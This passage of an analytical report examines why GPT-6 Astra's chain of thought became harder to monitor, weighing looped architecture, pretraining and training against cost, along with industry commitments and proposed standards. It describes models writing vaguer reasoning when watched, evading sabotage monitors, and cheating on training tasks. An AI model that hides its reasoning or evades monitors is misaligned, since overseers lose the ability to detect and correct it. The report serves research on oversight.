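Kahn emphasizes the efficiency of looping, while The Information's source described it as a way to improve performance. A developer can use the gain to reduce the number of weights or to improve performance. One speculative estimate quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* is based on the assumption that running a block twice improves performance as much as having about 1.38 times as many weights. On that assumption, a looped model with 7.25 trillion weights might perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion, and a looped model with 10 trillion might perform like an ordinary one with 13.8 trillion. These sizes are only examples, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which choice it made.

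*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published three days after Astra's release, gives three other causes for the decline in monitorability, none of which is saving money. These causes apply to OpenAI's reasoning models generally.

An early reasoning model such as o1 finished reasoning before it answered, so OpenAI could score the answer without scoring the reasoning. Newer models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other models. Developers have to supervise many of those messages because they affect the outside world. Training that improves the messages can also change the reasoning around them, much as Korbak and colleagues feared that training answers to look good would alter the chain of thought.

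Pachocki also thinks models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, which fits Astra's rise in controllability. The last cause he gives is better pretraining. A model that learns more in pretraining can do more in its forward passes, so it needs to write less.

OpenAI later published log-perplexity figures that support the point about pretraining. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports values of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is common, GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to choosing among about 2.1.

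The timing also fits, because Astra arrived while OpenAI's pretraining scores were improving quickly. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that these scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and began this improvement with GPT-5.3. However, OpenAI used a small set of unseen text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

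Korbak agreed that the fall in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence. He did not attribute it to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He found that controllability and no-CoT capability rose closely together across several generations of OpenAI models. This correlation covers few models, and a change in the training recipe could have raised both.

*Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether capability explains the whole decline, because monitorability fell further than earlier trends would suggest. It also notes that the losses in OpenAI's charts seem concentrated in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a model might have a reason to keep its thinking private. Training could have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, as happened at Anthropic, or newer pretraining data could contain many discussions of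 how companies monitor models.

Redwood says the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. This conflicts with OpenAI's account less than it seems to, because Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, while the fall in monitorability was relative to Sol. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, both would be within his factor of two, yet Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing the depths of Sol and Astra.

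Raschka argues that Astra's chain of thought is shorter because the model is more capable, not because of looping. As summarized in the Chinese edition of his article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. He compares Astra with the GPT-5.6 family, in which the smaller Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer tokens.

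His explanation for the shorter text is plausible, but the comparison with Luna is weaker evidence about monitoring. OpenAI found that smaller models with longer chains of thought tend to be easier to monitor, so Sol may well be harder to monitor than Luna, even though nobody objected to it.

### OpenAI's November study

OpenAI studied these causes together in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026). The study covers pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, it traces changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

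The researchers used two proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability shows how much a model can do without writing, and controllability shows how well it can shape what it does write. Their main results are:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity | Higher no-CoT capability |
| Some changes in architecture | Higher no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can raise controllability |
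| Model-generated training data | Can raise controllability |

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it calls both proxies imperfect. It adds that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Leaving out a word on request is evidently different from identifying what to leave out and omitting it unprompted.

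The pretraining result supports Pachocki's explanation. The architecture result also gives some support to Redwood's, because it confirms that a design change can help a model reason silently. But it doesn't establish that looping had a large effect in Astra, where OpenAI says it kept the depth low.

The result on reinforcement learning reverses a finding from only months earlier. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rose with model size but fell quickly with longer thinking and more training after pretraining. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. Scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

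During Astra's training, by contrast, Korbak found that controllability rose as reinforcement learning continued. The training, the tasks or the starting model must have differed between the two findings. One possible explanation is Pachocki's point that developers now mix reasoning with supervised messages. Another is that a model with better pretraining has enough spare capacity to follow instructions about its text while solving the problem. The evidence no longer supports a simple rule that more reinforcement learning makes the chain safer or less safe.

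Инк also lists the wish to save computation among the causes of the decline, but OpenAI's summary names only the four factors in the table. Инк cites OpenAI's earlier finding about the monitorability tax as support, but that finding doesn't show that saving money changed Astra.

### How much of the decline cost can explain

Cost could have contributed to Astra's silent ability through the architecture, and the size of that effect depends on how much of the ability comes from looping. The published figures allow a rough estimate. In the open-model experiments described earlier, models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, if Astra had twice the effective depth of its predecessor, its horizon would be about six times as long, which is enough to raise the expected 5 to 9 minutes to AISI's 30 or more.

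However, loops probably do less than separate layers. If running the layers twice helps only as much as having about 1.4 times as many layers, the same relationship gives a factor of about 2.3 and a horizon of roughly 12 to 21 minutes. Looping could then explain much but not all of the unexpected rise. Every step is uncertain because Sol's depth isn't public, the experiments used different models, and the 30 minutes may be inflated. Still, the estimate shows that a modest increase in depth could matter, so it is hard to dismiss the architecture just because Astra remains within a factor of two of GPT-4.

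Cost could also have contributed by encouraging shorter chains. Other developers have used length penalties in training, and OpenAI has the same reason to want cheaper answers. But there is no public evidence that it trained Astra with a harsh length penalty, and a more capable model might write less without one. A general habit of saving tokens wouldn't explain why Astra sometimes wrote in less specific terms when it knew a monitor was reading.

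The concentration of losses in sensitive tests is harder to interpret. Cost pressure could explain it, even though cheaper reasoning should be shorter everywhere. A length penalty tends to remove remarks about a model's motives, so it could do most of its damage in tests where the monitor needs those remarks.

The rise in controllability has no obvious connection with cost. It appeared in chains of equal length, and OpenAI links it to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Better pretraining, too, is mainly a way to make models more capable, though it also lets developers sell shorter answers.

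The evidence suggests that cost may have contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, but gives little reason to call it the main cause. No outsider can say what percentage of the drop it explains. OpenAI could make a much better estimate by training smaller versions of the model with and without looping, and with and without any length penalty, then comparing what a monitor catches in versions that perform equally well.

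Finding the cause would also help in choosing a remedy. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitorability in models whose chains had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor or training on synthetic documents. The method works on written reasoning, so it may restore some of what compression removes, but it wouldn't take away the hidden depth that looping adds.

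## Commitments, proposed standards and forecasts

OpenAI says it limited looping in GPT-6 Astra to keep the model's reasoning legible, but nothing obliges it to do the same in its next model. Researchers at all the leading American developers have publicly supported readable reasoning, but the companies' own statements are mostly aims, and the firmest omits the number needed to enforce it.

### What the companies have said

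OpenAI has said the most on this subject. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that reading the chain of thought might be one of the few effective ways to supervise superhuman models. On its alignment blog, the company says it aims to avoid strong optimization pressure directly on chains of thought. It is unclear whether a length penalty would count as such pressure, since a penalty of this kind acts on the chain but doesn't judge its content.

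In September 2026, Tech Brew's *Astra's black box problem* reported that OpenAI called preserving this kind of monitoring "a core goal" of its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". OpenAI was firmer in Astra's system card, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", which it didn't name, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

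Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A model also has to pass one safety review before OpenAI's staff can use it for practical work, and another before customers can use it. A poor result could stop a model at either review. But OpenAI sets the standard and judges whether the model has met it, with oversight from a committee of its own foundation's board.

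Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made weaker statements, mostly through their researchers. Staff from both contributed to the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability but is not binding. Anthropic also accidentally applied training pressure to its models' chains of thought, which shows that intending to avoid such pressure isn't enough. Google has released DiffusionGemma, which has a high opaque serial depth, so the company evidently doesn't require readable reasoning in every model it publishes. The same choice in a leading Gemini model would matter far more.

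The three companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations and, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to look nice. A company that found a much cheaper opaque design could reasonably argue that the "all else equal" condition no longer held.

Davies and Bearman propose four indicators. Two cover the quality of the chain (whether it reads naturally and whether it is faithful), and two cover the monitor (how much it detects and how much reading the chain improves detection). They checked what the three companies disclose and found that none covered all four.

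### What they have agreed since October

OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors come closest to a check on readable reasoning. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. One of the four claims they will test is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

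Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. According to the post, the arrangement still falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The arrangement also requires OpenAI only to give outsiders access, not to keep its models' written reasoning readable.

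The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, is broader and looser. It calls for internal controls, a team to oversee them, an outside assessor and a board committee. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies say only that they "believe" they "should" do these things. The accord uses the word "will" once, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set safety standards.

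In early December the signatories agreed to deadlines for their commitments, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They have until December 31, 2026 to form the internal team and hire an auditor, and until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place. The controls have to monitor models' alignment so that models don't access systems in unexpected ways. A company could probably meet that requirement by monitoring only its models' actions.

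The promise to meet may matter more than the controls. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. An agreement to give up a cheaper architecture would invite the same accusation. The newsletter suggests that the Accord might serve as the antitrust waiver that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for, but no court has tested that.

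Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who modeled it on the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Such a body could test for monitorability, but only after the developer had paid to train the model.

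### When one company's choice depends on another's

Suppose two companies each earn 10 points with readable models. A company that switches to a cheaper opaque design takes 4 points of business from its rival. Each opaque model also lowers each company's expected earnings by 2 points, because an accident at one would bring lawsuits and harsh rules for the whole industry.

| | B stays readable | B goes opaque |
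|---|---|---|
| **A stays readable** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| **A goes opaque** | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If company B keeps its model's reasoning readable, company A gets 12 points by switching and 10 by staying. If B switches, A gets 6 by switching and 4 by staying. Switching gives A 2 more points in either case, and the same is true for B, so both switch and get 6 points each instead of 10. Promises not to switch don't help unless someone can enforce them, because each company does better by breaking its own.

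The result changes if readable reasoning is useful to the company that has it. Suppose it is worth 3 points in easier debugging and in sales to customers who want assurance about what an agent is doing. A company that goes opaque loses those points:

| | B stays readable | B goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays readable** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 9 |
| **A goes opaque** | A 9, B 4 | A 3, B 3 |

Company A now does better by keeping its reasoning readable whatever B does, so no agreement is needed. The threshold is 2 points, the amount a company gained by switching in the first table.

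In an intermediate case, the benefit of staying readable might shrink when a rival switches, because fewer outside researchers would build monitoring tools and customers would stop expecting them. If the benefit is worth 3 points while both companies are readable but only 1 after the rival switches, A earns 10 by staying and 9 by switching when B stays. When B switches, A earns 2 by staying and 3 by switching. Each company then does best by matching the other, so A could switch just because it mistakenly believes B has.

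Pachocki seems to have had this third case in mind. When he disclosed Astra's approximate depth, he wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). In the first table, confused reporting wouldn't matter, because each company would switch regardless of what it believed about the other.

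Developers benefit from written reasoning. OpenAI uses chains of thought to catch models that cheat on their training tasks, and investigators relied on them to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face. The effect on sales is less clear, because customers don't see the raw reasoning and have to trust the developer to read it. Legal liability could either encourage or discourage written reasoning. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, but a company might also prefer not to keep a written record that a plaintiff could use against it.

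A company's gain from an opaque design is even less certain. The looped models described earlier saved at most about 18% of training computation in the best-matched tests, and a modest benefit from debugging could outweigh that. However, in an informal 2025 survey of people working on technical AI safety, the median guess was that reasoning in hidden states would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reached human-level generality, though answers varied hugely. If the true figure were near ten, the first table would probably be the right one.

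Developers may be able to keep written reasoning readable with fewer resources. Bakker and Anwar found that their extra training stage helped monitors predict unsafe responses even from models with undamaged chains of thought. The stage requires neither labelled examples nor a monitor to train against. Governments could also give developers more reason to keep reasoning readable by reserving contracts for models that people can monitor.

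### Publishing the depth

Redwood Research wants developers to disclose opaque serial depth. In the third case above, disclosure could be enough for both companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, because each could see that the other hadn't switched. In the first case, a company would only learn sooner that its rival had switched.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood has asked for information beyond a model's current depth, since a company could raise the number of loops later. He also wants to know whether a model's ability to reason silently or to get past a monitor has jumped above the earlier trend. This would reveal gains from better pretraining, which can't be seen from depth alone.

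Measuring depth also doesn't detect terse text, so the indicators that Davies and Bearman propose would complement it. They want outside parties to have access to the reasoning chains too. A developer worried about rivals copying its reasoning would probably find that access much harder to accept than publishing one number.

### A rule about results or about designs

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki in September to set up an industry-wide monitorability standard. He said the standard would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

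Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed one standard in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" means reasoning in hidden states). The proposal is his own and doesn't commit the company. Developers would use a model internally only if it failed, in tests, to carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught by a monitor. The model would do an ordinary task while secretly trying to complete a harmful one, and an equally capable model would act as the monitor. The monitor could use any method the developer uses in practice, including tools that read hidden states.

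The rule lets a developer pass by any method. A company could keep the text readable, or it could adopt an opaque design and build good enough tools to inspect it. Hubinger argues that supporters and critics of readable reasoning should both be able to accept this. He would start with a joint statement and doesn't propose a full ban yet.

He thinks the hardest part is deciding how much to train the model to evade the monitor before the test. A dangerous model passes if it gets too little of this training, because it doesn't try hard to evade the monitor. But almost any future model might fail if it is trained directly against the monitor.

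A reply to his post argues for banning opaque architectures as well. By the time a model fails the test, the company has spent a lot of money on it and wants to release it, so staff will argue over the method and settle for a little extra training to "fix" the result. The tests also cover only misbehaviour that people have thought of, whereas a readable chain of thought can reveal something nobody was looking for.

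The reply's best argument is that an opaque design might at first add little to what a model can do without writing, but give it an advantage that grows with each generation. Suppose models can currently do ten-minute tasks without writing. If the ordinary design doubles this each generation and the opaque one triples it, the next models manage 20 and 30 minutes, a difference a company could attribute to noise. Two generations later the figures are 80 and 270 minutes, and the company has built its whole training system around the opaque design.

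Hubinger answers that it is easier to get a technique removed once there is evidence that it does harm. He is probably right, but the evidence has to arrive while removing the technique is still practical. The reply suggests using both rules, and it also favors a version in which companies publish their test results without promising a particular score. That would give them less reason to manipulate the tests.

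Lawyers could define unlimited hidden recurrence quite precisely, but an architecture rule against it wouldn't prevent terse chains of thought or bigger ordinary models. Hubinger's rule would cover both, which is why another commenter describes it as partly a cap on capability.

### A common limit on progress

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed on November 22 that developers compare models by log-perplexity, on which lower scores are better, and agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor AI better. His example of a sufficient improvement in monitoring is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A recent OpenAI model scored about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

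According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set no initial limit or date, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Mint's *Explained* notes that Pachocki himself lists this problem and also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without improving the score.

The proposal addresses one cause of declining monitorability, since OpenAI found that models that predict better also tend to reason better silently. But it does little about cost. If every company had to stop at 0.70, companies would have to compete more on price, and a looped model that reached 0.70 with less computation would become more attractive. A limit like this would therefore also need a rule on depth or monitorability.

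### The October letter and the case for legislation

In October 2026, three researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, published a letter asking the company to preserve the monitorability of its leading models, let its safety researchers talk openly with people outside the company, and keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and breaching its trust, and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and believe the company dismissed them because they had pushed for commitments to preserve monitoring, as Understanding AI reports.

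The letter says that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations. Taken literally, this recommendation is much stricter than the rule in Astra's system card, which allows some further decline. It would also restrict much more than looping, because better pretraining improves silent reasoning too. OpenAI could hardly train a stronger model in the usual way without breaking the rule, unless it offset the loss of monitorability.

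Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks voluntary promises won't hold if deeper models work better. He favours legislation that lets independent experts examine companies' designs, and would consider banning a technique if its use would otherwise set off a race. He also wants voluntary commitments in the meantime, because governments aren't ready. Pachocki has also called for mandatory safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce.

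Lawmakers may instead restrict disclosure requirements. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. It would have stopped American states from requiring companies to publish safety tests, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation. It would probably also have blocked a state law requiring developers to disclose depth or monitorability. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section. Even a strong American law would not cover models that Chinese companies train and run in China.

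Some people at OpenAI doubt that readable reasoning deserves this much protection. Joshua Achiam argues that it was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that making it a principle could leave the industry relying on something bound to fail. His colleague Yo Shavit replied that expecting a tool to break eventually is a poor reason to break it early without a replacement. A ban could also backfire if it held for a few years and then collapsed, because companies would suddenly put enormous amounts of computation into designs that nobody had studied at that scale.

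### Roger's line and the "13 Arguments"

The answer to Fabien Roger's forecasting question, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, is yes if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through words or pieces of words while a model generates a response. The words have to make sense to at least some human readers, but they don't have to be a faithful account of the reasoning.

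By Roger's count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so a model could make 250 such passes between tokens before it crossed the line. Astra is far below the line. Even if GPT-4 needed 1,000 operations per pass, Pachocki's factor of two would put Astra at no more than 2,000. The full-bandwidth transformer carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so at GPT-3's size it would cross the line after about 250 tokens.

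Roger's criterion therefore separates designs well but is a weak guide to how safe a model is. Astra was noticeably harder for monitors to read at 2% of the limit or less, which fits Geoffrey Irving's objection that only very low limits on depth guarantee much. Joey Yudelson roughly estimates that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors in one set of sabotage tests. If that held from 400 operations to 100,000, the ability would double nearly three times before the model reached Roger's limit. Loops should increase this ability less than new layers do, so this figure is probably too high for a looped model.

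*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025) argues that recurrence across tokens becomes more practical as reinforcement learning takes up more of the total computation, since the slowdown mostly affects pretraining. Suppose recurrence makes pretraining five times as expensive and leaves the cost of reinforcement learning unchanged:

| Share of computation spent on reinforcement learning | Total cost with recurrence |
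|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 times as much |
| 50% | 3 times as much |
| 90% | 1.4 times as much |

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* asks whether OpenAI has passed the point where carrying hidden states from token to token is worthwhile. Astra is weak evidence that it has, because Astra loops within a token, which keeps most of pretraining parallel and could be worthwhile without much reinforcement learning. A leading model that carried hidden states from token to token would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has reported one.

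The same author is less worried about a race to hundreds of loops, since the largest looped models in published research use only two to four. But he thinks someone is much more likely to reach a hidden depth of 10,000 operations, a tenth of Roger's threshold, with a looped model than with an ordinary one.

### Earlier expectations and late 2026

Most numerical forecasts about readable reasoning are informal. A commenter on Hubinger's proposal put the chance that designs with unlimited hidden depth become a problem at roughly 25%, with a question mark. The same commenter thought developers would definitely face the problem of ordinary models' text drifting towards something unreadable.

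In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, the fictional leading company adds hidden-state reasoning and memory in March 2027. OpenAI's use of looping came six months earlier than that, but in a much weaker form. Thomas Larsen at first took the news as a sign that reality was ahead of the scenario, but he later withdrew his alarm.

Expectations about models' control over their own reasoning proved wrong much sooner. In March 2026, OpenAI began reporting measurements of this control in its system cards and presented the low scores as good news for safety. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% on chains of 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder. Six months later, Astra scored 60.9%. Its test used shorter chains, but that explains little of the rise. A company that had based its safety plans on the March result would have had half a year to replace them.

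Silent reasoning also improved sharply. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of the tasks, Astra would solve about 68%.

Mowshowitz concluded in September that if the decline came purely from rising capability, chain-of-thought monitoring was unlikely to last another year without active improvement, and might not last six months. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon expects tools that read models' internals to do at least as well as chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Greenblatt doubts that such tools will be strong by then, but says they could still outperform chain-of-thought monitors if the chains lose nearly all their value first.
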